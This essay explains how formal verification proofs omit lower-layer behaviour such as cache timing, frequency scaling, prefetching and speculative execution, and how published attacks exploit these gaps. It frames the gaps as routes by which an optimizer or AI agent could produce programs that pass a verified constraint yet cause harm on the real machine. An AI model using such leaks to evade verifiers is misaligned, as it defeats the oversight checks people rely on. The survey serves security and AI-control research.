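# How optimizers can exploit leaks between abstraction layers in verified systems

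## What a proof about a layered system covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that software or hardware has a stated property. For example, a proof can show that the machine code a compiler produces behaves like the source program, or that an operating system kernel prevents one application from overwriting another's memory. Such proofs rule out errors that testing could miss. But they cover a mathematical description of the system, which engineers write at a chosen level of detail. The real machine does much that the description leaves out, and some of that behavior can violate the proven property.

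Security researchers have found many such gaps by hand. A newer question is whether automated search will find them too, for instance when an evolutionary algorithm or an AI agent looks for the highest-scoring program or plan that a verifier will accept. The verifier checks the description, but the score may depend on what physically happens. The search could therefore settle on a candidate that is provably safe in the description but harmful when run on the machine. How likely this is depends partly on what the proof covers.

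### One write, several layers

In C, the line `x = 7` means that the variable `x` now holds 7 and every other variable keeps its value. The compiler turns the line into a machine instruction that copies a number from a register to a memory address. The machine instruction uses this address instead of the name `x`, and the processor converts the address into a physical location using tables that the operating system has set up.

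The circuits do even more. The 7 goes into a buffer and then into a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor, where it may displace other data. It reaches main memory later, or never if the program overwrites it first. There it becomes a pattern of electric charge on tiny capacitors, which drain, so the memory has to rewrite them many times a second. All of this takes time and draws current.

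Each of these accounts describes an abstraction layer, a level of description that hides the details of the level below. Programmers could not work without hiding these details, and neither could anyone writing a proof, because a proof that had to track every capacitor would be too long to finish.

### Refinement

To carry a result from one layer to another, verification engineers prove *refinement*: every behaviour of the concrete system, seen through a stated mapping, is one that its abstract specification allows. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, described the mapping as a function from the states of the lower-level specification to the states of the higher-level one. It has to turn each step below into a step above. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, a 2013 paper on a small operating system kernel of that name, give the resulting relation between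 a concrete machine $C$ and an abstract machine $A$ as

$$C \text{ refines } A \iff \forall s, \sigma:\ \text{execution}(C, s, \sigma) \subseteq \text{execution}(A, s, \sigma)$$

where $\text{execution}(C, s, \sigma)$ is the set of observable states that $C$ can reach from state $s$ through the sequence of transitions $\sigma$. The concrete machine may do less than the specification permits, but never more. The practical gain is large. One can prove a property about the short abstract specification and inherit it for the long program, which by the estimate of Murray and colleagues saved them about a factor of ten in effort.

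A toy memory shows how this works and how it can fail. The abstract specification has two bits, $(x, y)$, and one operation, write $v$ to $x$, which takes $(x, y)$ to $(v, y)$, so a write to $x$ never changes $y$. The concrete device has two capacitors with charges $c$ and $d$ between 0 and 1, and the mapping takes any charge above 0.5 to 1 and any other charge to 0. Suppose the engineer models a write as "set $c$ to $v$ and leave $d$ alone". Then every concrete write maps onto the abstract write, and the refinement proof succeeds.

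Now suppose that in the real device each write to $c$ also lowers $d$ by 0.2, and that $d$ starts at 1. The first two writes lower $d$ to 0.8 and then 0.6. Both values still map to $y = 1$, so comparing the device with its specification would reveal nothing wrong. The third write lowers $d$ to 0.4, which maps to $y = 0$. Under the mapping, this is a write to $x$ that changes $y$ from 1 to 0, and no step of the abstract specification does that.

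The drain is a *cross-layer leak*, which is an effect in a lower layer that the verified model omits and that can break the property proved in the model. The theorem remains true because it is about a device without the drain. Whether a user sees a wrong bit depends on how they use the memory. If the hardware tops up $d$ often enough, a user who writes occasionally never sees one, but someone who tries many rapid patterns of writes soon will.

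A leak doesn't have to change the abstract state. Suppose the drain is gone but a write takes slightly longer when $y$ is 1. The mapping discards durations, so the real device refines its specification and every theorem about the values of $x$ and $y$ holds for it, even though anyone who can time writes precisely can still read $y$.

### Secrets and refinement

That last case is about confidentiality, which needs its own definition. The usual one is *noninterference*, which means that changing secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's version, in which deleting every command from users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe.

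Noninterference compares runs with one another, whereas a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" can be checked on each run alone. Refinement preserves rules of the second kind. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs, $T$ the set of runs that the specification allows, and $T'$ the set of the implementation's runs. If $T \subseteq P$ and $T' \subseteq T$, then $T' \subseteq P$.

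The argument breaks down for secrets. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that holds a secret bit $h$ and whose specification lets it output 0, 1 or the value of $h$. Written as pairs of secret and output, its possible runs are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Either output can occur with either secret, so the possible outputs reveal nothing about $h$. A programmer could implement this as a system that always outputs $h$. Its runs, (0,0) and (1,1), are a subset of those the specification allows, so it is a correct refinement even though it reveals the secret every time.

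Carroll Morgan calls this the Refinement Paradox. A specification that permits either output does not require a fair coin toss, so whoever builds the system may choose the output by any rule, including one that uses the secret. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for exactly the properties that a system keeps when any of its runs are removed. A policy that requires the system to look deterministic to a low-clearance observer passes this test, because it leaves no visible choice to exploit.

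The seL4 team had to deal with this problem. Murray and colleagues used a form of noninterference that refinement preserves, but it tolerates no unpredictability that a user could see. Their attempt at a proof exposed several places where the kernel made visible choices based on data in its C memory that the abstract specification did not contain. Each was a potential covert channel, an unintended path that a sender can deliberately use to signal to a receiver. Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The method covers only state that the kernel reads. Murray and colleagues note that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between applications, the proof might well still hold despite an obvious channel.

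### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is perhaps the best place to see a full set of such conditions, because its developers publish them. The kernel has three main guarantees. Functional correctness means that its C code (8,830 lines in the 2013 paper) refines the abstract specification. Integrity means that an application can change only what its access rights allow. Confidentiality is the noninterference result. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* has seven entries, and all but the last support all three guarantees.

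Two of them concern code that the proofs skip. In the ARM version, about 340 lines of assembly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and access the hardware directly. Some 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a consistent initial state. Every later step builds on that state, so an error in the boot code would mean that the theorems no longer apply to the running kernel.

The proof assumes that the processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts, within their operating conditions and free of tampering. The developers separately assume that the assembly code handles the caches and the store of recent address translations correctly, and that these do not affect what the kernel does. For virtual memory, they proved a set of conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, but they did not check by machine that the set was complete. They say readers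 have to trust them on this.

Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. The kernel's access rights do not restrict such a device, so one that misbehaves could overwrite the kernel. Either the system must have no such devices, or someone must verify their drivers too.

The seventh assumption, which is needed only for confidentiality, is that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers write that they know this is false. The noninterference theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which include storage inside the kernel but not timing. Murray and colleagues add conditions on the set-up that also matter only for confidentiality, for example that the timer is the only source of interrupts.

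The *trusted computing base* is the hardware, software and assumptions that a proof relies on but does not prove. It can shrink as more parts are verified. In 2013 the seL4 proofs relied on the compiler, but today, on some processor architectures, an automatic tool checks the compiled binary against the C code, so the compiler no longer needs to be trusted. *Granite* (2026) verifies a processor at the level of its circuit design, so that design no longer needs to be trusted either. The proof still relies on several things, including a hardware-software contract of about 700 lines, which formally states what the processor computes and what it may reveal; an abstract model of the memory; the core of the proof checker; and the program that prints the circuits out in a hardware language. Joining this proof to one about software removes the need to trust the contract, but the memory model and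 the physical chip must still be trusted.

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a critical essay on what security proofs deliver, quotes the seL4 researcher Gerwin Klein on the benefit of such a proof. Evaluators can look for weaknesses in the proof's assumptions instead of in thousands of lines of C. Klein says of the assumptions, "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." He meant this to help evaluators, but it is equally useful to attackers.

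### Where the faults turned up

If proofs move the doubt into the trusted computing base, faults in verified software should gather there. Two studies allow a check.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

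One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers have proved that its translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which first reads the C program and at the time had no proof. In one, the compiled code compared −1 with 1 incorrectly. Two more bugs arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor lacked a limit that exists in the processor itself, a lower layer. The instruction for reserving stack space has a 16-bit field for a number, but the model allowed numbers of any size, so CompCert emitted some that did not fit. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler, the next tool down, to catch such values, and it did.

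Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation stages after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. One of them, John Regehr, later tested two newer versions with a million random programs each and again found no CompCert bugs, though by then the unverified compilers GCC and Clang did nearly as well on the same tests. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, audited the parts of the system outside the proof and found that most of the known bugs were in the final stage, which expands and prints the assembly code. The nuclear control platform described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) compiles its code with CompCert and strictly avoids the extensions that have no proof.

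*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the thin code between the verified program and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. More than eight months of searching turned up no bug in the protocols themselves, while four unverified systems of the same kind had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year.

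The shim bugs are ordinary mistakes. Chapar's servers sent updates over a network protocol that can duplicate packets, but the verified algorithm required a reliable network, so a stale duplicate could overwrite newer data. Verdi's code deleted its old snapshot from disk before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps lost all the data in the snapshot. Fonseca and colleagues caution that they studied only three systems, all research prototypes. Still, both studies support the same conclusion, and the components that held the bugs were small, typically a few hundred lines.

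### A false proof, a wrong specification, a false assumption

Murray and colleagues observe that when attackers break a system with a security proof, either the proof was invalid, its assumptions did not hold, or the proven property was weaker than people thought or meant something else. These problems call for different remedies.

A false proof is one that a verifier accepts although the statement does not follow. For example, when the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool read only the first part of the output and reported success, so any program would pass. An independent checker can catch crude failures like this, and faults deep inside proof checkers are rarer and subtler.

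If the specification is wrong, a valid proof establishes the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. One routine, in an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The routine passed every proof obligation, and only test values for the larger versions exposed the error. AI agents can also help find defective specifications. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified-software tasks, agents could prove that a specification was defective. They exposed 38 defects in nine of the tasks, and people confirmed each one by hand.

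When an assumption is false, the proof and the specification can still be correct, but the model does not match the world. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that alters memory cells without writing to them. A successful Rowhammer attack on a verified system does not refute the proof, which assumes that a cell changes only when something writes to it. Cross-layer leaks are failures of this kind. Rechecking the proof with more verifiers would not reveal them, because every verifier would examine the same model, so finding them requires testing the machine. Some leaks can be classified in more than one way. Of seL4's timing channels, one may say that an assumption is false or that "confidentiality" means less in the theorem than it does in conversation.

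### Search under a proof requirement

In nearly all of these cases people made the faults by accident, and arguments for trusting verified software tacitly rely on this. Monniaux and Boulmé, for instance, think it highly unlikely that a bug in the proof checker let a faulty optimisation into CompCert, because its designers would not exploit such a bug deliberately and could hardly do so by mistake. This reasoning is sensible for well-meaning human designers.

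It carries over less well to an *optimizer*, meaning any process that searches many candidates for one with a high score. The search may use evolution, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or AI agents. Even without ill intent, an optimizer can produce a candidate that no honest engineer would write. A natural safeguard is a *verified constraint*, a condition that a checker must prove about a candidate program or plan before it may run. If the checker is sound, the constraint removes every candidate that breaks the property in the model, but not those that break it only in the machine.

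Fonseca and colleagues in effect ran a small early trial of search under such a constraint. IronFleet's server discards duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. They wrote a tool that disabled random parts of the server's code and ran the verifier on each result. When they pointed it at three functions, the tool needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that no longer discarded duplicates and still passed. The gap it found was in the specification, one layer up from the hardware, and the search could have taken many more attempts without guidance to the right functions. But the tool made only random edits and had no model of IronFleet's weaknesses.

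## Timing channels beneath proofs of confidentiality

A program can find out what another is doing by timing its own work, even when the two have separate memory and run on a kernel proven to prevent any exchange of stored data between them. This is perhaps the best-studied leak beneath a security proof, and it usually occurs through the cache.

### How a shared cache carries information

A cache keeps copies of recently used memory in lines, typically of 64 bytes. The lines are grouped into sets, and each memory address can be cached in only one set. Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* reports measurements on an Intel i5-3470 processor, whose four cores share a 6 MB last-level cache with 8,192 sets of 12 lines each. Main memory is far larger than the cache, so many addresses compete for each set, and they may well belong to different programs.

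*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes *prime-and-probe*, the usual way to exploit this competition. Suppose a victim reads an address in one cache set if a secret bit is 0 and in another if it is 1. A spy first fills both sets with its own data, waits while the victim runs, then times how long each piece of that data takes to read again. If the victim's read has evicted one of the spy's lines, that line takes longer to read, and the set it was in reveals the bit. The spy never accesses the victim's memory, and its reads return only its own data, unchanged.

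The delay is easy to measure. Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 loads from the innermost cache and 100,000 from main memory. Virtually all the cache loads took 44 cycles, including the overhead of the timing code. Over 98% of the memory loads took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took fewer than 200. By Intel's figures, a load from the last-level cache takes 22 to 39 cycles longer than one from the innermost cache, so a threshold of 120 cycles separates data still in some cache from data that is not.

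Yarom and Falkner used such delays to recover a secret key from the encryption program GnuPG. Its RSA decryption raised a number to a secret power. For each bit of the exponent, it squared the running result, and if the bit was 1 it also multiplied, so the sequence of squarings and multiplications reveals the exponent. The attack relied on operating systems keeping one physical copy of a program's code for everyone who runs it. A spy program evicted chosen lines of that code and timed how long they took to reload. It recovered an average of 98.7% of the exponent's bits from one decryption or signature when both programs ran on the same operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines, though the machines were otherwise idle.

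The attack is cleaner with shared code but doesn't require it. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a prime-and-probe attack on another GnuPG decryption routine, with the spy on a different core. The spy could detect each call to the squaring function in cache set 119, and the gap before the next call was long if the key bit was 1 and short if it was 0. Public clouds are much noisier than a laboratory, but attacks still work there. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) demonstrates a complete attack by one customer's program on another's signing code in Google Cloud Run.

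Code without a secret branch can leak through the addresses it reads. Fast implementations of the AES cipher look up entries in tables at positions that depend on the key. Suppose a cache line holds 16 of a table's 256 entries and one encryption makes 40 lookups in that table. If the lookups are spread evenly, the chance that the encryption never touches the line is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{16}{256}\right)^{40} \approx 0.076$$

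which matches the figure of 0.0757 in *AutoLock* (2017). When a spy finds the line untouched, it knows that none of those 16 entries took part, and for a known output this rules out some values of a key byte. Over many encryptions, the wrong values drop out.

### What the 2013 theorem covers

The seL4 information-flow theorem is not a weak result. Its threat model treats all application code as malicious and allows the applications to work together. They may run any instructions and make any calls to the kernel. The kernel divides the system into partitions, and a policy lists which partition may send information to which. The core condition that Murray and colleagues proved is, in slightly simplified notation,

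$$s \overset{p}{\sim} t \ \wedge\ s \overset{\text{sched}}{\sim} t \ \wedge\ \left(r \rightsquigarrow p \Rightarrow s \overset{r}{\sim} t\right) \ \Rightarrow\ s' \overset{p}{\sim} t'$$

$s$ and $t$ are two reachable states, $s'$ and $t'$ are the states one step later, and $r$ is the running partition. The relation $s \overset{p}{\sim} t$ means that partition $p$ has the same contents in both states, and $r \rightsquigarrow p$ means that the policy lets $r$ send to $p$. So the contents of $p$ after a step can depend only on what $p$ and the scheduler held before, and on the contents of $r$ if the policy lets $r$ send to $p$.

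"Contents" includes memory that applications can reach, processor registers, interrupt settings and the kernel's own records. To prove the condition for a switch between partitions, Murray and colleagues had to show that nothing carries over in the registers or in a page of memory that passes from one partition to the next. The proof attempt also exposed a channel that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when the last reference to it is deleted, so a program that deletes its own reference might learn whether another program still has one. The fix was to keep an extra reference that no program can reach.

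However, the model's state includes neither cache contents nor the duration of a step, so a read that takes 44 cycles leads to the same $s'$ as one that takes 280. Time appears in the model only as a stream of timer interrupts, which drive a fixed schedule that every partition is allowed to know. This is why *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) observes that the seL4 verification has no concept of time.

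Besides shared caches, Murray and colleagues pointed to a timing channel in the kernel itself. A program can make a system call just before its time slice ends, and because the kernel runs with interrupts off, the next partition starts late. They argued in 2013 that nobody could fully prevent such channels on ordinary hardware, and that the best hope was to limit how fast they leak information.

If a program's own running time depends on its secret, the programmer has to close that timing channel. But only the operating system controls the hardware that programs share, so according to Buckley and colleagues, it should close the channels that run through that hardware.

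### Constant-time code

Programmers who write cryptographic code follow a discipline called constant-time programming. The code must not branch on a secret or use a secret to compute a memory address. Programmers also avoid instructions, such as division on many processors, whose duration varies with their operands. Despite the name, a constant-time program may take longer on a longer message, but its timing must not depend on the secret.

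Suppose a program has to choose $u$ if a secret bit $b$ is 1 and $v$ if it is 0. Instead of branching, it computes a mask $m$ that is all ones when $b = 1$ and all zeros when $b = 0$, and then evaluates

$$(u \wedge m) \vee (v \wedge \neg m)$$

bit by bit. Both values enter the calculation either way. Similarly, a program can read every entry of a small table and keep the one it wants, which is slower but uses the same addresses every time.

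This discipline has an exact definition. Let $L(x, k)$ be the list of branches taken and addresses used when the program runs on public input $x$ and secret $k$. The program is constant-time if

$$L(x, k) = L(x, k') \quad \text{for all } x, k, k'$$

This is noninterference for an observer who sees the list, and tools can prove it for real cryptographic libraries. Ruling out timing leaks requires two more premises, both of which have failed. The processor must run the program that was checked, and the program's running time must depend only on the list, not on the values it computes with.

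### Compilers, frequency and prefetching

A compiler can introduce a timing leak that the source code doesn't have. The C standard doesn't count time as part of a program's behaviour, so a compiler may replace a masked selection with a branch if it estimates that the branch will be faster. The compiled program still computes the right result, and a correctness proof for the compiler would normally allow the change. In 2024 Antoon Purnal, of the cryptography company PQShield, found such a leak in the reference code for ML-KEM, a new standard for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. At some optimisation settings, the Clang compiler replaced a mask derived from a single secret bit with a branch on that bit. Purnal's demonstration, called Clangover, recovered a complete key in about ten minutes by timing decryptions.

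The maintainers moved the selection into a separate file so that the compiler could no longer infer that the value was only one bit. This works unless the compiler optimises across files. Sturdier repairs change the compiler itself. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved in 2020 that a modified version of CompCert preserves constant-time behaviour as well as meaning. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits developed a selection operation for LLVM, the toolkit on which Clang is built, that optimisers have to leave unchanged. Neither repair helps a library compiled in the ordinary way, so careful projects also inspect or test the machine code.

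*Hertzbleed* (2022), by Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues, concerns the second premise, which can fail even when the machine code is perfect. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within power and heat limits. The power that an instruction draws depends partly on the data, for example on how many bits change from one value to the next, so under sustained load the data can affect the frequency. One run may then take longer than another with exactly the same number of cycles, and someone across a network can measure the difference.

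Wang and colleagues attacked SIKE, at the time another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. They found inputs that made the computation keep producing zeros if two neighbouring key bits differed. Processing zeros draws less power, so the processor ran faster and the server replied sooner. The attacks recovered the full key from two constant-time implementations in 36 and 89 hours.

SIKE no longer matters, because mathematicians broke it by other means a few weeks later, but the frequency effect remains. Intel and AMD published advice for programmers and said they did not plan to change the processors' microcode. Switching off frequency boosting usually stops the leak but slows the processor considerably, and it can fail on machines with a low power limit. In 2023 Wang and colleagues extended the method to other cryptographic schemes and to graphics processors, where a web page could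 use it to infer pixels from another site.

*GoFetch* (2024), by Boru Chen and colleagues, exploits a prefetcher, the part of a processor that predicts what data a program will need next and loads it into the cache. Most prefetchers base their predictions on the addresses a program has used, but the one in Apple's M-series processors also examines the data itself. If a value in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored at that address. This defeats the rule behind constant-time code, that a program must never use secrets as addresses, because the hardware can use them that way on its own.

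An attacker sends the victim an input chosen so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right. The attacker then checks the cache for signs of a prefetch. Chen and colleagues extracted keys from implementations of RSA, Diffie–Hellman and two quantum-resistant schemes that were all meant to be constant-time. On the M3, software can turn off the prefetcher by setting a processor flag for data-independent timing. The M1 and M2 have no such switch, and a software update cannot add one. Programmers can move cryptographic work to those chips' slower cores, which lack the prefetcher, or disguise secret values with random numbers before they reach memory. Intel's 13th-generation processors contain a similar prefetcher, but it acts under stricter conditions, and the attacks did not work there.

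Code that follows every constant-time rule can still leak secrets through its running time, and the cause may arise only after the code is written.

### Partition, flush and pad

The operating system's defence is more general and does not require applications to cooperate. Ge and colleagues call it *time protection*, by analogy with memory protection. It separates security domains, which are groups of programs that the security policy is meant to keep apart. Wherever hardware state can affect speed, the operating system must either divide that state between the domains or reset it before the next domain runs.

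Large caches can be divided by *page colouring*. The operating system hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and a page's physical address determines which part of the cache it can occupy. Pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. A cache of size $S$ with $w$ lines per set and pages of size $P$ has

$$\frac{S}{wP}$$

colours. The second-level cache of the x86 processor that Ge and colleagues tested holds 256 KB with 8 lines per set, which gives 8 colours. If one domain has only pages of four colours and its neighbour only pages of the other four, neither can displace the other's data. But the innermost cache, at 32 KB and 8 lines per set, has a single colour and cannot be divided. The same goes for the branch predictors and the other small stores inside a core, so the system has to flush those at every switch.

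Flushing the data cache creates another timing channel. The processor must write modified lines back to memory before emptying the cache, which takes longer the more lines a program has modified. The kernel therefore waits a fixed time, long enough for the worst case, before starting the next domain. It must also keep one domain's interrupts from arriving while another is running.

Even the kernel's own code is a shared resource. Ge and colleagues gave two programs separate cache colours but a single kernel. By choosing which system calls to make, one program could send the other 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits a second. The researchers had not tried to make the channel efficient. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak to less than a thousandth of a bit per round.

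They measured leaks by estimating the mutual information between a sender's actions and a receiver's timing measurements, which is the average number of bits the receiver learns from each input. Noise makes the estimate positive even when there is no leak, so they also shuffled the data to find how large an estimate could be by chance. The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a bit.

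| Processor and channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Largest value consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, innermost data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, address-translation buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, innermost data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, duration of the cache flush | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

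The x86 second-level cache still leaked even though the system divided it into colours. Ge and colleagues suspect the prefetcher. With the data prefetcher off, the estimated leak fell to 6.4, still above the threshold of 4.1. The x86 processor also had no usable instruction for flushing only the innermost caches, so their kernel read through a buffer as large as the cache to push everything else out. Whether this clears the caches completely depends on replacement rules that Intel doesn't document.

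On Arm, every channel tested fell within the range expected by chance, but this is limited evidence that nothing leaked. Ge and colleagues say that samples can never prove the absence of a leak, and some of the thresholds are high. In one Arm flush test, the threshold was 0.237 bits, so a fairly large channel could have passed.

The protection slowed the system only modestly. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on x86, compared with 271 for flushing every cache, and switches happen only about every 10 milliseconds. Most of the benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower on x86 with half the cache, and most ran less than 1% slower on Arm.

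The remaining repairs have to be made in the hardware, where the gaps are. Nils Wistoff and colleagues added an instruction called `fence.t` to a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. It resets all of the core's state that the instruction set does not describe, then waits until a specified minimum time has passed. According to Buckley and colleagues, it closed every known channel of this kind on that processor. It needed 0.4% more silicon and took no longer than flushing the data cache alone. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a newer version of the platform, which also has a last-level cache that software can divide into partitions of different sizes and flush one at a time. The mainstream x86 and Arm processors that the seL4 group has tested lack at least part of this support.

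### The unfinished proof

It may seem hopeless to prove anything about time on a processor whose exact timing nobody outside the manufacturer knows. Heiser, Murray and Klein, in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, found a way round this. Let $m$ be the hidden state that affects the running program, such as the contents of its caches, and let a step advance the clock from $t$ to

$$t' = t + f(m)$$

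where $f$ is some fixed but unknown function. If $m$ is the same whatever the other domain's secret was, then so is $f(m)$, and the proof never has to say what $f$ is. A question about time thus becomes a question about stored state, which the seL4 team already knew how to handle.

In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley and colleagues turned this idea into a machine-checked definition and proved that a generic model of an operating system satisfies it. Applying it to seL4 has been harder. In 2013 the seL4 team protected confidentiality under refinement by removing visible choices from the specification. That will not work for a cache, because manufacturers deliberately leave its behaviour unspecified. Buckley and colleagues instead track the set of addresses that a domain might access. If the whole set lies inside the domain's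 partition, any order of accesses within it is safe.

Their first plan was to update this set as the abstract kernel ran. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a status report from September 2026, explains that they gave this up because the set changed in more than 125 places where many existing proofs relied on nothing changing. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others. They now fix the set in advance and prove that the kernel's references to its objects never point outside it. At the time of the report, they were still working on that proof for the abstract specification. They must then extend it to the C code, which touches addresses that the specification does not mention. Liang (2025) has worked on that step in *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*.

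The group's intended theorem covers a single core and domains that do not communicate. Allowing even one-way communication can leak information back to the sender. If the sender may write to a shared buffer and the receiver may only read it, the receiver's reads still displace cache lines, and the sender can detect this by timing its own memory accesses. Sison reports that copying the data between separate buffers closes this path but adds 19 to 34% overhead per page. The group is building a faster version on the new partitioned cache.

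On a machine with several cores, a program can also signal by varying how much it uses the shared memory bus. Heiser and colleagues know of no current hardware that can divide the bus strictly enough to prevent this, and have set the problem aside.

The finished proof would also depend on a hardware contract guaranteeing that software can partition or flush all state that affects execution time. Hertzbleed casts doubt on that assumption, because neither colouring nor `fence.t` cools a chip or restores its power budget. Buckley and colleagues exclude physical channels such as temperature and power draw. A domain that ran hot could in principle slow the next one, unless the operating system also fixed the clock frequency.

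## Speculative execution and programs that passed a safety check

The rules for constant-time code, like most safety checks on programs, cover the instructions that a program reaches. Modern processors also execute instructions that the program never reaches. The processor discards the results, but by then those instructions may have changed the caches. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this, and others have been adding variants since.

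### Running ahead of a bounds check

When a program reaches a test such as "is `i` less than `N`?", the processor may have to wait hundreds of cycles for `N` to arrive from main memory. In *speculative execution*, the processor predicts the result from the test's past outcomes and continues along the predicted path without waiting. This saves time when the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the processor restores the registers and memory to their earlier state and restarts on the correct path.

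After a wrong guess, the processor restores only the state that the instruction set describes. Data that the abandoned instructions fetched stays in the cache, and the branch predictor, the circuit that makes the guesses, keeps its updated records. In the instruction-set model, the abandoned instructions never ran, so a proof in that model doesn't cover their effects.

Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Secure Speculation*, explain the attack with a function much like this one:

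```c
if (i < N) {
    v = a[i];
    return b[v * S];
}
return 0;
```

An untrusted caller chooses `i`. The array `a` has secret entries from position `N` onwards, and `S` is large enough to put `b[0]` and `b[S]` in different cache sets. In the instruction-set model, the function never reads a secret entry, and a verifier could easily prove this.

The attacker first calls the function repeatedly with small values of `i`, so that the processor will predict that the test succeeds. Then it primes the two cache sets for prime-and-probe and calls the function with `i` equal to `N + 2`. The processor predicts that the test will succeed, reads the secret `a[N+2]` into `v`, and then reads `b[v * S]`. When the test fails, the processor discards `v` and returns 0, as the program requires. But the read of `b[v * S]` has already touched one cache set if the secret was 0 and the other if it was 1, so the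 attacker can learn the secret by probing the two sets.

One repair is a *fence*, an instruction that delays later reads until the processor has finished the test. Cheang and colleagues show that a fence works either before the first read or between the two reads. In the second position, the processor can still fetch the secret entry speculatively, but that fetch reveals only the entry's address, which the attacker chose. The entry's value would leak through the second read, which the fence prevents from running speculatively.

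Putting fences everywhere slows programs down. Cheang and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 50% on some workloads from Spectre protections that Linux later switched off by default. But it is hard to tell from reading the code where a fence is needed. Suppose the function always reads `a[0]` instead of `a[i]`. If `N` is at least 1, an ordinary call reveals `a[0]` through the cache anyway, so speculation reveals nothing new. If `N` is 0, no call should read the array, but speculation still can, so the same code is vulnerable. A tool that only matches suspicious patterns will therefore miss some leaks and report some that don't exist.

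### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network packets. The modern system for this is eBPF. eBPF programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a checker called the verifier examines each one first. It follows the paths through the program, tracks the values each register could hold, and rejects the program if any path might access memory it shouldn't. The kernel then translates an accepted program into machine code.

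This resembles the situation of an AI whose programs must pass a verifier before they run. The programs' author may be hostile and can submit any number of them, and the verifier checks only each program's instructions.

The verifier is a large C program that has had ordinary bugs, but Spectre would have defeated even a bug-free one. The Linux kernel commit message *Fall back to nospec for Spectre v1* gives a small example. The program exits if a first condition is true, otherwise does something harmless, exits if a second condition is true, and then performs an unsafe operation. Both conditions are always true, so no real execution reaches the unsafe operation, and a verifier would be right to conclude this. But a processor that guesses wrong at both tests still reaches it speculatively.

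Kernel developers responded by making the verifier check mispredicted paths too. According to *VeriFence* (2024), the verifier in Linux 6.5 rejected a whole program if it found a single unsafe speculative path. Unprivileged users could not run harmless programs that were rejected this way, and privileged users had to turn off the protection to run them. VeriFence instead accepts the program and inserts a fence before the unsafe instruction. Speculation cannot pass the fence, so the verifier does not have to check the speculative path beyond it. The kernel adopted this approach in 2025.

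The added check can itself have bugs. Gerhorst (2026), in *Fix stack slot index in nospec checks*, replies to Nuoqi Gui's patch for one of them. When deciding whether a four-byte stack write needed a fence, the verifier could inspect the wrong half of an eight-byte slot and omit the fence. The model of speculation may also be too narrow, since following both sides of every conditional branch covers only one kind of guess the processor makes. Zhu and Biondi (2025), in *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks*, exploit errors in the processor's record of recent branches. Their eBPF demonstration leaked kernel memory at 24,628 bits (about 3 KB) per second.

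### A kernel that trains itself

Spectre version 2 exploits a different prediction, the destination of an *indirect branch*, which jumps to an address that the program computes as it runs. An attacker who can influence this prediction can make the kernel jump briefly to the wrong code. The attacker's target is a *disclosure gadget*, a few instructions that read a secret and then use it to form an address. Linux closed eBPF to unprivileged users after researchers demonstrated that attackers could use it to supply both the branch and the gadget.

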